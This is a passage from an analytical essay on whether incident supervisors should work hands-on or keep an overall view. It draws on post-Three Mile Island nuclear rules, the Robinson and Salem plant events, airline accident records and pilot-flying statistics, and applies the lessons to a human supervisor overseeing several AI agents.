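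The 1979 task force also tried to protect the supervisor's attention by moving other people out of the control room. It gave the person in charge authority to limit entry, and allowed only senior licence holders to take over command. Engineers and managers were to work from a nearby technical support centre, while spare operators and technicians waited elsewhere for orders. For AI incidents, the equivalent would be to keep executives out of the channel the supervisor uses to give instructions.

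### What happened to the technical advisor

The task force thought crews also needed someone who could interpret what they were seeing. It considered more engineering training for operators, an extra engineer on every shift, engineers on call, and better computers and displays. It saw long-term merit in the training and the displays, but neither would provide a person dedicated to monitoring safety. It called the on-call option unacceptable because an advisor could be most valuable early in an event. It therefore chose the extra engineer on every shift, who became the shift technical advisor.

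An advisor needed a degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and specific training in how the plant behaves in accidents. Between emergencies, the advisor was to study equipment failures and operating errors at the plant, along with reports from similar plants. Of the measures that accompanied the rule, the advisor requirement deals most directly with the failure to understand the open relief valve, because telling a supervisor to look at everything is of little use if nobody on the shift can explain the readings.

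In its 1979 letter to plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it preferred the advisor as a short-term solution but would consider other ways of providing the same two functions, assessing accidents and learning from operating experience.

By the early 1990s, the protection had weakened at some plants. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review of shift staffing, 79 sites had dedicated advisors, but at 20 of them the advisor was only on call. This was close to the arrangement that the task force had rejected in 1979. The regulator's staff doubted whether an on-call advisor could stay sufficiently aware of the plant's configuration and status. An advisor called in to help operators understand an incident might therefore have an out-of-the-loop problem.

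Some plants gave advisors a second job during emergencies, such as leading the fire brigade or handling communications. An advisor leading the brigade would be busy with the fire instead of thinking about the reactor, which was supposed to be the advisor's only duty. Where a plant had merged the advisor's post with a senior operator's and had only two senior operators on shift, one of the two people sharing command would also be responsible for independently checking their decisions.

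Plants and their operators gave different accounts of whether shifts had enough people. In an industry survey, 110 of 113 licence holders replied, and all 110 said their staffing was adequate when judged against two recent incidents. But a survey by the regulator's staff found that operators at some plants worried about handling certain complex events.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then had researchers study seven plants, partly by walking through accident sequences on site. According to its summary, the plants had not used a systematic method to decide how many people they needed, although such methods existed. Plants with reactors from similar suppliers made significantly different decisions in the walk-throughs, so their control-room crews did very different things. All seven normally had more staff than the minimum, but they were also trying to cut costs. The commission decided it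 lacked the basis for a general rule and closed the issue without new requirements, though it kept the option of acting against individual plants.

A company that wants to borrow the nuclear rule for its AI agents has to pay for the second person on the night shift as well as copy the sentence about the supervisor.

### A judgement, not a test

The task force chose its recommendations by "engineering evaluation and qualitative professional judgment", and decided each by a two-thirds majority of the members present. It based them on its first month of work and did not compare crews whose supervisors stood back with crews whose supervisors joined in. Even so, its members were confident that later investigations would not overturn their short-term recommendations.

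The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (October 1979) was a little more cautious. It called the technical foundation of its further recommendations solid but accepted that other investigations might affect them. It identified the industry's neglect of the human element as the main deficiency exposed by the accident. According to the report, designers had tried to build a fail-safe machine and had used automatic systems to limit what operators could do, without thinking enough about the part people would still play. The experts who told supervisors to keep a broad view were therefore not arguing for less human involvement overall.

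The regulator did estimate numerical benefits for some related measures, but those estimates also rested on judgement. In one case in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record, analysts assumed that a programme to improve plant procedures would reduce errors by operations staff by 30%. With that assumption, the estimated frequency of core melt in pressurised-water reactors, the type used at Three Mile Island, fell from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000 reactor-years. This 28% reduction mostly reflects the assumed 30% reduction in errors. The record gives no estimate for the item on shift supervisors.

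The rule's spread to plants and training guides also adds little evidence that it works. San Onofre adopted it because the regulator required something similar, and its procedure repeats the task force's advice without giving new reasons for it. Several documents based on one judgement should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

That judgement still deserves some weight, because the people who made it understood reactors and other experts reviewed their work. But they were studying a crew that had failed. If a supervisor elsewhere had personally closed the right valve and ended an incident in two minutes, there would probably have been no task force to write about it. Experts who study only failures can easily overestimate how often hands-on work leads to failure. The rule's record in later emergencies, such as the 2010 fire at the Robinson plant in South Carolina, is a separate matter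 from the reasons for adopting it.

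## What investigations of single emergencies found

At the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina, the supervisor lost the overall view while directing the response, and investigators did not record him working the controls. Sixteen years earlier, at Salem in New Jersey, a supervisor took the controls, and the worst moment came just after he gave them up. In one airline accident, the captain joined his crew in fixing a light, and in another, the captain returned to the cockpit too late to understand what he saw.

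### Robinson, 28 March 2010

In *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant* (2010), Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors reconstruct an electrical fire at the plant. The reactor was at full power at 18:52 when an electrical cable failed and caught fire. A circuit breaker should have isolated the fault in less than a second, but it had no control power. Its indicator light had been out since November 2008. Staff had changed the bulb twice and then given the repair a low priority. The fault lasted 12 seconds, triggered an automatic reactor shutdown and left part of the plant without electricity.

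The shift supervisor, called the shift manager at Robinson, and the shift technical advisor were at a handover meeting outside the control room. They returned at 18:54 with news of the fire. The control room supervisor and one reactor operator were already working through the emergency procedures. At 18:56 the second operator started the fire procedure, which involved calling out the plant's fire brigade and the local fire department and took him about 30 minutes.

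During that half hour, the reactor was cooling much too fast because some steam valves had failed open when they lost power. Water shrinks as it cools, so the reactor's pressure fell, and at 19:00 the emergency pumps started automatically. The seals that keep reactor water from escaping along the shafts of the reactor coolant pumps were also at risk. Either of two sources could cool them, but a valve had closed and cut off one, and the other drew on a tank that was running dry because an automatic switch to a larger tank had failed.

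| Problem | Began | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling too fast | 18:52 | 19:25 | Steam valves closed after an accidental loss of power |
| First source of seal cooling cut off | 18:52 | 19:31 | Operators noticed the closed valve and opened it |
| Battery charger without power | 18:52 | 19:31 | An operator restarted it, nine minutes after the deadline |
| Tank for the second source running dry | 19:00 | 19:51 | Operators saw at 19:46 that the switch had failed, and changed tanks by hand |
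| Damaged electrical equipment still faulty | 18:52 | 22:34 | The crew restored power to it and started a second fire |

The second source of seal cooling failed at 19:37, six minutes after the operators had restored the first. The crew never stopped the rapid cooling themselves. It ended when the main steam valves closed by accident. An operator on his way to restart the battery charger had knocked the handle off another breaker. The plant's own investigators concluded that this cut power to some instruments, and losing those instruments made the valves close.

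At 21:26 the crew switched from the emergency procedures to an ordinary procedure for a shut-down reactor, which assumed the plant was undamaged. One of its steps was to reset protective relays. An alarm still showed the fault that had tripped them, but at 22:34 the crew tried the reset, and power returned to the damaged equipment.

The event released no measurable radiation. NRC analysts estimated about a 1 in 24,000 chance that such an event would lead to reactor core damage, which was high enough to justify a full inspection team.

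According to the inspectors, the shift supervisor had two main failings in the first part of the event. He and the technical advisor, the two people best placed to see the whole situation, were both working out which official emergency level applied, and neither kept track of the reactor's temperature or water level. The supervisor also called the crew together for updates so often that he interrupted the emergency procedures and slowed the operators down.

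Classifying the emergency and briefing the crew are command tasks. The 1979 rule would not have helped much if he had read it as an instruction to stay away from the controls. At the ferry company, the equivalent would be a supervisor who never opens the payments code but spends the time before the backup on grading the incident and writing to managers.

### Was it the role or the staffing?

Later in 2010 the regulator listed what had made the Robinson event so hard, in the NRC's *Sample Selections for Reviewing Licensed Operator Examinations and Training* (2010), a guide for its inspectors. One item is a "Shift Manager with weak command and control skills". Most of the others concern the crew and its workload:

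- The plant had the minimum number of people on shift.
- The technical advisor had been in the post for about a month.
- The senior operator in the control room usually worked as a reactor operator, while the operator tied to the fire procedure usually worked as a senior operator.
- An experienced senior operator, who might have helped in the control room, was leading the fire brigade.
- The crew had never trained for a fire combined with the loss of several electrical supplies.

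Two people had therefore more or less swapped jobs, and the one who usually supervised spent the first half hour on the fire procedure. The shift supervisor's arrangement followed the plant's guide to emergency procedures, which called for a licensed operator to handle the fire while the other two dealt with the reactor. Both people left at the panels told inspectors that they had missed having a third person to make independent checks. The NRC left open whether the plant's use of its operators was adequate.

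The inspectors did not divide the blame between role and staffing, but the separate problems allow a rough attempt.

The emptying tank was the clearest failure of monitoring. A low-level alarm came on, and the written procedure for that alarm was to change tanks by hand. A third operator, or a supervisor who was watching the panels, would probably have caught the problem. When the reactor operator finally tried to change tanks, he set the valves wrongly, and the technical advisor, who was by then looking at the plant, caught the mistake.

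Having more people watch the temperature might not have stopped the rapid cooling. Two crew members said they had expected the emergency pumps to start, because the reactor was cooling at the rate they had seen in the simulator after losing a coolant pump. But that exercise had begun at half power, and at full power the same failure is less likely to set off the pumps. A shift supervisor with the same training could easily have misunderstood the temperature trend as they did. The simulator was also wrong about the closed valve, which stayed open in every exercise where it should have shut.

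Other crews had shown the same weakness in monitoring. Inspectors sampled six sets of simulator evaluations from the previous two years, and four contained criticisms of how crews had monitored or controlled such basic conditions. One crew had not noticed that steam valves were open.

Staffing is a much weaker explanation for the second fire. By 22:34 the second operator had long since been released from the fire procedure, and the brigade had reported the all-clear two hours earlier. Engineers were available in the plant's outage centre, but the shift supervisor did not ask them to assess the electrical damage. The inspectors thought that a thorough check of the control panels before the crew changed procedures could have revealed the problem. The crew had time for that check, and the supervisor was responsible for ordering it.

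On this reading, thin staffing and misleading training explain most of what went wrong in the first hour, and the supervisor made it worse by becoming absorbed in classification. The second fire is stronger evidence of poor command, because the crew went from emergency to ordinary operation without anyone asking whether the plant was back to normal. That mistake had little to do with being hands-on or with the narrowing of attention that a rush of alarms can cause. A supervisor of AI agents could make the same mistake by restarting a stopped agent before checking that its fault had gone.

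### Salem, 7 April 1994

At Salem a supervisor did leave the command role to work the controls. On 7 April 1994 marsh grass from the river was clogging the cooling-water intake of the first reactor, and five of the six circulating pumps stopped. Operators had to cut power quickly, at up to 8% a minute. They were moving the control rods by hand, since the automatic rod control had been out of service for about a month. (Martin (1994), in *Salem 1 Augmented Inspection Team (AIT) Findings*, adds that even the automatic system could not have coped with that rate unaided.)

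The NRC's *Information Notice No. 94-90* (1994) records that shift management at Salem sent the technical advisor to help restore equipment and a spare reactor operator to the intake. The most senior person on shift, whose title was "senior shift supervisor", went to the turbine building, where he deliberately bypassed an interlock to try to restart a pump. Only two reactor operators and the control room supervisor, whose title was "shift supervisor", remained in the control room.

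The control room supervisor then told the operator at the reactor controls to go and transfer the plant's electrical loads. The reactor looked stable, but its power was still falling because operators had added boron, which absorbs neutrons and takes time to mix with the cooling water. The reactor's temperature dropped below the permitted minimum before anyone dealt with it.

When the supervisor saw the temperature falling, he began withdrawing control rods himself. He soon realised that he was no longer directing the crew, and stopped. But he let the operator finish the electrical work while the temperature went on falling, and only then told him to raise the power. He didn't say that he had already moved the rods, or how far and how fast to raise the power. The operator, who was fairly inexperienced, had noticed that the temperature was below the limit but did not make this clear to the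 supervisor. Between 10:44 and 10:47 the operator raised power from about 7% to 25%. Because power had earlier fallen below 10%, a protective limit at 25% had come back into force, and the reactor shut down automatically.

The low temperature and a false reading of high steam flow then together triggered the emergency injection of water. The system filled completely, and relief valves opened more than 300 times to hold the pressure down. A second injection followed at 11:26.

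The inspectors concluded that the supervisor could not direct the operators while he was operating the control rods himself. Summers (1994), who had led the inspection, listed this in *Salem Enforcement Panel* among the potential violations for regulators to discuss, describing it as leaving the position of "observing the big picture". A later chronology in the same file records a $500,000 penalty for the whole event, including neglected equipment and management failings.

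Of the nuclear cases, this one supports the rule best, but the sequence of events complicates it. The supervisor worked the rods only briefly, and the shutdown came after he had gone back to command. He made an equally damaging error in going back, because he handed over a half-finished task without explaining what he had done or where to stop. If he had stayed at the rods, he might have avoided the limit, since he at least knew what he had changed, but nobody would have been directing the other two operators.

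The supervisor would have had no reason to take over if he had kept the reactor operator at the reactor controls and let the electrical transfer wait. Martin includes slides from the inspectors that separately criticise his assignment of the operator to the transfer. Because the hands-on work resulted partly from this bad command decision and from his superior's decision to go and fix a pump, it would be odd to count the event only as a case of one supervisor touching the controls.

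The handover matters for people who favour moving between the two roles. If the ferry supervisor rewrites half of the payments agent's retry rule and then gives the job to a colleague, the colleague needs to know which lines she changed, what is still wrong, and when to stop and call her.

### Eastern Air Lines 401, 29 December 1972

The captain of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 handed the flying to the autopilot and then helped with a repair. As the airliner approached Miami at night, the light that confirms the nose wheel is locked down did not come on. The captain broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and, at about 23:36, told the first officer to engage the autopilot. The first officer removed the light fitting and could not put it back properly, so the captain began helping him. The captain also sent the flight engineer to a compartment below the cockpit to look at the wheel.

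Somebody probably nudged a control column, which released the autopilot's hold on the altitude. The aircraft began a gentle descent over the Everglades, where no lights on the ground could reveal it. At about 23:40 a chime warned that the aircraft had left its altitude, but none of the crew reacted. An air traffic controller saw a low altitude on his screen and asked how things were coming along, but didn't mention the altitude. The nose wheel had been down the whole time when the aircraft hit the ground at 23:42, killing about a hundred people.

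The National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident to the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes, while the faulty light preoccupied them. This is the clearest example of attentional narrowing among these cases, and the narrowing affected the whole crew.

But it isn't clear that it mattered whether the captain worked on the light himself, because he could also have missed the descent while telling the first officer how to refit it. The crew needed one person whose only job was to watch the aircraft. Any of the three could have done it, and the captain was responsible for assigning someone. He may have thought the autopilot made this unnecessary. A supervisor who leaves five AI agents running while she repairs a sixth makes a similar assumption, and an agent can stop doing what she expects with as little warning as the autopilot gave.

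### Air France 447, 1 June 2009

Air France Flight 447 is a test of the opposite risk, because its captain was in the cockpit for the last part of the emergency but never took the controls. He had left two co-pilots in charge at about 02:02, during a night flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, to take a scheduled rest. At 02:10 ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled and no longer produced enough lift to support the aircraft.

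The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. The stall warning had sounded for most of a minute and stopped at almost the moment he came in, because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. He stood behind the two co-pilots and tried to work out what was happening. The aircraft struck the Atlantic at 02:14, less than three minutes after he returned, killing all 228 people on board.

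France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that the crew never understood that the aircraft was stalling. This included the captain, who was not occupied with the controls and could see both sets of instruments. He could not make sense of the readings because he had missed the events that would have explained them. Bainbridge had described the same difficulty for plant operators called in to take over at short notice.

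Even so, the accident is weak evidence for hands-on work. The co-pilot at the controls had felt and caused every change in the flight path, and he didn't recognise the stall either. The captain had been away when the trouble began, so his case is better evidence about arriving late than about watching from the start without touching anything. It applies most directly to the colleague whom the ferry supervisor wakes at 02:15. Even an expert looking at the current screens may be no better off than the captain was, unless someone explains what the agents did in the first few minutes.

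### What case reports can't settle

The objection that the 1979 rule was based only on the study of a failure also applies to all four of these cases. Grass had clogged Salem's intake repeatedly in the spring of 1994. Operators often reduced power while special teams cleared the screens, and once they took the turbine out of service without further trouble. Martin's findings do not cover what the supervisors did on those days. If some of them also moved the rods for a minute, the case against doing so is weaker than it looks.

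Leaving out the successes can change the conclusion. In a hypothetical set of 100 emergencies, the supervisor does some hands-on work in 80. Eight of those 80 end badly, as do two of the other 20, so the risk is 10% either way. But an investigator who studies only the ten failures will find a hands-on supervisor in eight of them, and might well recommend a rule against hands-on work.

Hindsight is a separate problem. The inspectors at Robinson knew that the low-level alarm on the tank was important, but the crew, if they heard it at all, heard it among many others during a fire. The order to raise power at Salem was vague, but probably nobody would have analysed its wording if the operator had happened to stop at 20% and the reactor had stayed on. Investigators can guard against hindsight by asking what a competent person would have done with the information available at the time. The Robinson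 inspectors partly did this when they asked the operators how their training had affected their actions.

The phrase "poor command" needs the most caution because it can merely restate the outcome. If the evidence for weak command is that the crew missed a falling water level, weak command can't also explain why they missed it. The Robinson findings include both observations of conduct and restatements of the outcome. An observer could have noted that the shift supervisor interrupted the procedures with too many updates before knowing how the evening would end. The finding that he "did not ensure" monitoring of the main readings mostly restates the fact that nobody monitored them. The regulator later mentioned his weak skills in a list, without an example or any assessment from before the fire.

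At Salem, the utility's own investigation named the operators' errors as the root cause, and Martin criticised it for not trying to find out why they had made them. The inspectors judged command weak before the shutdown and good after it, although the crew then overlooked a rise in temperature that led to the second injection. In this case at least, the inspectors were more careful than the utility in that they did not automatically rate command as bad because the result was bad.

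Findings about specific acts are therefore more useful than judgments about leadership. The strongest here are that two people with a broad view both took up the same classification task, that a supervisor handed over the rods without saying what he had done, and that three airmen worked on one light. Each shows how a supervisor's choices can leave no one watching an emergency. Learning how often that happens, and whether it happens more to supervisors who take the controls, would require records of many more events.

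## What airline accident records show

Airlines have records of many more events, and the way their crews divide the work makes it possible to compare flights where the captain is at the controls with flights where the captain is monitoring. The captain is in command for the whole flight, but the captain and the co-pilot usually alternate flights at the controls. The pilot flying controls the aircraft by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the flight path, the aircraft's systems and the other pilot. The person in command is therefore hands-on in about half of all flights. If it made no difference to safety which pilot was flying, about half of all accidents should happen with the captain flying.

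Nobody assigns the roles at random, so this is not a controlled experiment. According to SKYbrary's online reference page *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, the captain decides before each flight who will fly all or part of it. Some authorities and airlines require the captain to fly in very low visibility or at difficult airports such as Aspen and Funchal. A captain who is monitoring usually also handles the radio and the aircraft's systems.

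### Studies up to 2020

In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major accidents to which the crews of American airliners had contributed. The captain was flying in 30 of them. If captains flew half of all flights and the role made no difference, the probability of 30 or more would be about 1 in 10,000. The Board said it could draw no conclusion from the imbalance. It also found that in 31 of the 37 accidents, a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge another's errors. Becker and Ayton (2024), in *Effects of flight crew role assignment on aviation accidents and incidents*, describe this and other early work before presenting a much larger study of their own.

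Early results were mixed. Orlady (1982) examined 245 pilot-reported incidents and found that takeoff problems were more common when the captain was flying, but landing incidents were more common when the co-pilot was flying.

Jentsch, Barnett and colleagues (1999), in *Who is flying this plane anyway?*, used more than 300 reports from the US Aviation Safety Reporting System to study situational awareness as well as outcomes. Becker and Ayton report that the captain was flying in 142 of 221 airline incidents involving crew error, and the co-pilot in the other 79. Jentsch and colleagues found that captains lost situational awareness more often when flying than when monitoring, across aircraft types, phases of flight and weather conditions. The pilot flying was also more likely to lose awareness than the other pilot.

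This is probably the most relevant of the early findings, because it concerns the captain's own awareness. But aviation professionals had to judge that awareness from reports of flights that had gone wrong. A captain who lost track of the situation without consequences would not have appeared in the sample. Lapses by the pilot flying are also easier to detect, because they show in the aircraft's movement.

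Beveridge, Henderson and colleagues (2018) scanned 673 studies and kept 18 for their review, according to Werfelman's *Role Playing* (2018). By Becker and Ayton's count, 16 of the 18 found that performance depended on which pilot had which role. The other two were accident reviews, one by Boss (2012) of 50 accidents and one by Khatwa and Roelen (1997). Khatwa and Roelen collected 156 fatal accidents but could identify the pilot flying in only 24. With 24 cases, a standard test would detect a true 70:30 split only about four times in ten, so their result is weak evidence that the roles don't matter.

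The figure of 16 out of 18 may still overstate the evidence. Interviewed for *Airline captains should do more supervising and less flying* (Dolan, 2018), Beveridge said that the studies probably shared a common heritage and that much of the evidence came from accidents and incidents. He wanted more observations of normal flights and thought it very likely that the answer would not be binary.

Simulators avoid some of these problems, because researchers can choose who flies and give everyone the same conditions. Behrend and Dehais (2020) put 62 airline pilots through a landing with a tailwind in which company procedures required them to break off and go around. Only about half did. Captains and co-pilots did not differ significantly when they were flying, but when they were monitoring, significantly more captains than co-pilots started a go-around. This suggests that captains are better monitors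 than co-pilots. It does not show that flying makes a captain's decisions worse, which would require comparing captains who were flying with captains who were monitoring.

### 841 accidents and incidents

Becker and Ayton wanted to know whether the imbalance had survived decades of training in crew teamwork. They took events from 2000 to 2020 from a commercial database in Hamburg that covers accidents and incidents worldwide. They left out collisions between aircraft, most events on the ground, military flights, small aircraft, and events due only to technical faults. They could establish who was flying in 841 of the remaining 2,293 events.

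The captain was flying in 597 of these and the co-pilot in 244, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. In hull losses, where the aircraft was destroyed or damaged beyond repair, the ratio was 163 to 41, or 4 to 1. The captain's share of events ranged from 66% for North American airlines to 83% for those in South America and the Caribbean. It also rose over the two decades, although the training should have lowered it.

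The ratio can be read as a difference in risk only if captains and co-pilots fly equally often. To check this, Becker and Ayton looked at collisions with birds and other wildlife, which should not depend on who is flying. In the 30 cases where they could tell who was flying, it was the captain in 14 and the co-pilot in 16.

Independent researchers do not appear to have replicated or challenged the analysis since 2024. Becker's doctoral thesis, *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making* (2024), extends the analysis but uses the same events, so it is not independent confirmation.

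### How large is the difference?

The size of the imbalance depends heavily on which events one counts and how:

| Events counted | Captain flying | Co-pilot flying | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, by who was at the controls when it mattered | 597 | 244 | 2.4 to 1 |
| All, with takeovers and double inputs moved to the co-pilot | 490 | 351 | 1.4 to 1 |
| All, by who was flying originally | 506 | 335 | 1.5 to 1 |
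| Hull losses | 163 | 41 | 4.0 to 1 |
| Aircraft with a technical fault or an emergency on board | 119 | 37 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Events the crew could not have prevented | 45 | 26 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Wildlife strikes | 14 | 16 | 0.9 to 1 |

The first three rows differ because pilots sometimes change roles in flight. If a co-pilot bounced a landing and the captain took over and crashed, Becker and Ayton counted the captain as flying. They did the same when both pilots worked the controls at once. These cases account for 107 events in the captain's column. Moving all of them to the co-pilot's column leaves a split of 490 to 351, still more uneven than chance would explain.

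That correction goes slightly too far, because in 13 of the double-input cases the captain had been flying from the start. Three captains had also handed control to the co-pilot. Counting strictly by the original roles gives 506 to 335.

The better count depends on the question. The first row shows who had the controls at the decisive moment, but it attributes to captains some landings that were already going wrong when they took over. An airline deciding who should fly needs the count by original role. Medical researchers reason similarly when they compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, even if some later switched. For a general policy on roles, 1.5 to 1 is therefore a fairer figure than 2.4 to 1. Becker and Ayton report the reassigned count only for all events together, so the hull-loss ratio remains uncorrected.

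Even the ratio of 1.5 to 1 assumes that captains fly half of all flights, and 30 wildlife strikes are too few to establish that precisely. Captains were flying in 14 of the 30, which is statistically compatible with their flying anywhere from about 28% to 66% of flights. If they flew 60%, the ratio of risks would fall from 2.4 to 1.6 on the original count. On the most cautious count, it would fall from 1.4 to 0.9, and captains would no longer have the higher risk. Because pilots commonly alternate, a 60% share would be surprising, but the wildlife strikes don't rule it out.

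Becker and Ayton could also identify the pilot flying in only 36.6% of the sample, because investigators don't have to record it. The totals for captains and co-pilots would be equal if the captain had been flying in 38% of the 1,452 unidentified events, or 45% on the most cautious count. Investigators may mention the pilot flying mainly when it seems relevant, for instance when a captain ignored a co-pilot's warning, which would inflate the captain's share. But Becker and Ayton point out that captains might also under-report minor incidents in which they were flying, which would reduce it.

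Captains may also take the harder flights. Suppose 50 flights in every 1,000 are difficult and carry ten times the usual risk. The captain flies 40 of those 50 and 460 of the others, so each pilot still flies 500. Captains would then have about 1.5 times as many accidents even if the role itself had no effect. The wildlife strikes would not reveal this, because they would still divide about evenly between the two pilots. Jentsch and colleagues found their effect in different kinds of weather, which counts against weather as the whole explanation, but flights can be difficult for other reasons.

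Becker and Ayton's data allow another check. If the captain's role affects safety through the crew's performance, it should make no difference in events that no crew could have prevented. Hull losses fit this prediction well. The captain was flying in 149 of the 179 that they judged preventable, but in only 9 of the 19 that they judged unpreventable. Less serious events don't fit it, because the captain was flying in 68% of the preventable ones and 69% of the unpreventable ones. Something other than crew performance probably contributes to the imbalance in those events. It could be how investigators report roles, or that captains take over after a technical failure.

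The evidence is therefore strongest for hull losses, but it has two weaknesses. First, Becker, an airline pilot, judged preventability himself where investigators had not addressed it. An independent pilot checked 32 events and agreed with all of those ratings. Second, harder flights could produce the same pattern, because crews can often avoid accidents in bad weather by not attempting the landing.

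### Routine flights and emergencies

Most of these events differ from the ferry supervisor's situation, in which something has already failed. Of the 1,076 events that Becker and Ayton could classify, 72.2% happened to airworthy aircraft with no emergency on board. The figure is high partly because they excluded events caused only by technical faults. When they added back an estimate of those, it fell to 53%. They also counted flights in bad weather or under time pressure as normal, so some of these crews were under heavy strain.

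Of the events, 156 involved a fault or an emergency, and the captain was flying in 119 of them. In 16 of those 119, the captain had taken over from the co-pilot in an announced change. If those 16 are counted as the co-pilot flying, the captain was flying in 103 events and the co-pilot in 53, a ratio of 1.9 to 1. This subset is more relevant to incident response than the full 841, but its smaller size makes the figures less precise. The captain's share was 76% in these events and 70% in normal operation, a difference that could be due to chance.

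### Overload, inexperience or deference

Beveridge and colleagues proposed three reasons why crews might do worse with the captain flying. Flying may overload the captain, the co-pilot may lack the experience to monitor well, or the co-pilot may notice an error but hesitate to challenge a superior.

Jentsch and colleagues' findings on awareness support the overload explanation, since attentional narrowing would affect whoever is at the controls. Werfelman adds that some earlier studies found captains took longer to make decisions when they were flying. Behrend and Dehais's simulator results fit the inexperience explanation better, because captains and co-pilots differed only when they were monitoring. Inexperienced co-pilots may also misjudge a risk or underestimate the time they have to respond.

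Deference has contributed to some of the worst accidents. Before two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killing 583 people, one captain had suppressed concerns raised by his crew. Co-pilots may worry about their careers, and according to Werfelman's summary, even a captain's silence or a mildly dismissive comment can discourage them from speaking up. Whoever is flying also gains some authority from that role, so a co-pilot who challenges a flying captain must overcome the authority of both rank and role. In one study, monitoring pilots were more assertive about an external threat than about the other pilot's mistake.

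Becker's thesis offers some indirect evidence. In events where he could find the co-pilot's age, the average was 34.5 when the captain was flying and 39.1 when the co-pilot was. Younger co-pilots may speak up less, or captains may listen to them less. But captains may also keep the controls more often when they have a young co-pilot, which would produce the same difference without any deference. Becker also found a larger imbalance among airlines from countries with more hierarchical cultures, but the association was no longer significant once he allowed for the pilots' age and experience.

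Captains can also be reluctant to intervene. Becker quotes an earlier study in which a captain admitted staying silent to preserve team spirit. In Becker's own surveys, pilots were generally hesitant to take control from a colleague.

The three explanations can't easily be separated using accident records, because both pilots' roles change at once. When the captain takes the controls, the captain gains a demanding task and the co-pilot becomes the monitor. A comparison with crews of two equally qualified captains would help, since it would remove much of the difference in rank and experience. Becker and Ayton accept that it is still unknown how much each cause contributes.

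For the ferry supervisor, the explanations lead to different advice:

- If overload is the main cause, working on the payments code will reduce her awareness however good her colleagues are. She should hand the repair to someone else, even to a slower programmer.
- If inexperience is the main cause, the best judge of the whole service should do the watching. That is probably the supervisor while her agents understand only their own tasks. If monitoring software became better than she is at spotting faults across all six agents, this argument would favour giving her the repair.
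- If deference is the main cause, the danger is that nobody corrects her work. An agent has no career to protect, but one that carries out every order without objection would leave her just as exposed. She would need a colleague or an agent with instructions to question her changes and the power to pause them.

The deference explanation also limits what the airline figures can show about awareness. Even if captains understood the situation equally well in both roles, accidents would still be more common with the captain flying if co-pilots corrected captains less often than captains corrected co-pilots. A supervisor who works alone has no co-pilot to defer to her, so on this account she could not learn from the figures how hands-on work affects her own understanding, though she could take them as a warning about working without a second person.

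### Why captains take the controls

A 2004 report edited by Sexton drew on this work to recommend that a captain who is flying when the workload becomes high should hand the aircraft to the co-pilot. In the events Becker and Ayton studied, crews almost always did the opposite, with captains taking over from co-pilots in 52 of the 55 announced changes of control. Such changes were more frequent in events with a fault or an emergency (11%) than in normal operation (6%).

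Becker and Ayton suggest that captains may not know the recommendation, may not trust the co-pilot, or may feel that the person responsible should be flying. Rules that reserve difficult landings for captains could reinforce that feeling. A simulator study by Palmer, Lack and Lynch (1995) found that captains started more transfers of control than co-pilots, whichever role they were in.

However, taking over is often reasonable. A captain who sees the co-pilot about to land badly may have only seconds to act, and monitoring would be of little use if the monitor never intervened. The 52 takeovers come only from flights that ended in an accident or incident, so they show what captains tend to do under pressure, but not how often taking over makes matters worse.

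In another 55 events, both pilots worked the controls at the same time. They pushed in opposite directions in 22 of these, although the procedures require a monitoring pilot who takes over to announce it. A supervisor who edits the payments code while the payments agent is still editing it creates the same problem. Pausing the agent first would be equivalent to announcing "I have control".

### The monitored approach

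Some airlines have procedures that keep the captain off the controls until it is time to land. In a monitored approach, the co-pilot flies the aircraft down towards the runway while the captain monitors. If the captain can see enough to land, the captain takes the controls and lands. Otherwise, the co-pilot flies the go-around. The reference article *Monitored Approach* notes that the name causes confusion, because pilots have to monitor every approach.

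Last (2013), in *Eliminating “Cockpit-caused” Accidents*, argues that airlines should use a version of this on every flight. Last, an airline captain who campaigns for the method, divides tasks by whether someone can correct a mistake in time. The junior pilot should do most of the flying, where mistakes can be corrected, while the senior pilot supervises. The senior pilot should handle the takeoff and landing and make the two decisions where a mistake can't be corrected in time: whether to stop or continue at the critical speed on takeoff, and whether to land or go around at the minimum height in poor visibility.

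He also argues that under the usual arrangement, a monitoring co-pilot spends nearly all of the flight helping the captain and must then, perhaps once in a career, switch to stopping the captain. Last thinks training can't make this switch reliable, especially where people strongly respect rank. Under his scheme, the senior pilot usually makes the correction, and it is normal for a senior pilot to correct a junior one.

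The same division of work could suit the ferry company. A colleague or an agent could draft the repair to the payments code, because the supervisor can reject a bad draft before it goes live. She would decide herself whether the 03:00 backup runs and whether any agent may delete a booking. These decisions take little time but are hard to reverse, so they suit someone trying to keep an overall view.

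Last's evidence comes from an unnamed airline that ran two separate operations with similar pilots, one using the conventional method and the other delegation. Over seven years and about 1.5 million flights, the airline attributed almost three times as many events per flight to faulty flying technique in the conventional operation. But the two operations mostly flew different aircraft, and the average flight lasted 4 hours in one and 1.2 hours in the other. On the one aircraft type they shared, with flights of similar length, the conventional operation's rate was about 1.7 times as high. That comparison is fairer, but it rests on fewer flights and on an advocate's account that no journal has reviewed.

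Many airlines use the method only in bad weather. According to *Monitored Approach*, the captain typically decides to switch to it during the flight, based on the latest reports. Last objects that forecasts can be wrong and that crews who rarely use a procedure get little practice in it. He also argues for delegating the task at the start, because small problems tend to accumulate until the captain is too busy to recognise that it is time to delegate.

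Becker and Ayton warn that under a permanent division of roles, captains who never flew would lose their skill, as Bainbridge's argument would predict. They suggest exploring a system in which two qualified captains alternate command from flight to flight, and the one in command always monitors. Under Last's proposal, captains would keep practising takeoffs and landings but would do less of the flying in between.

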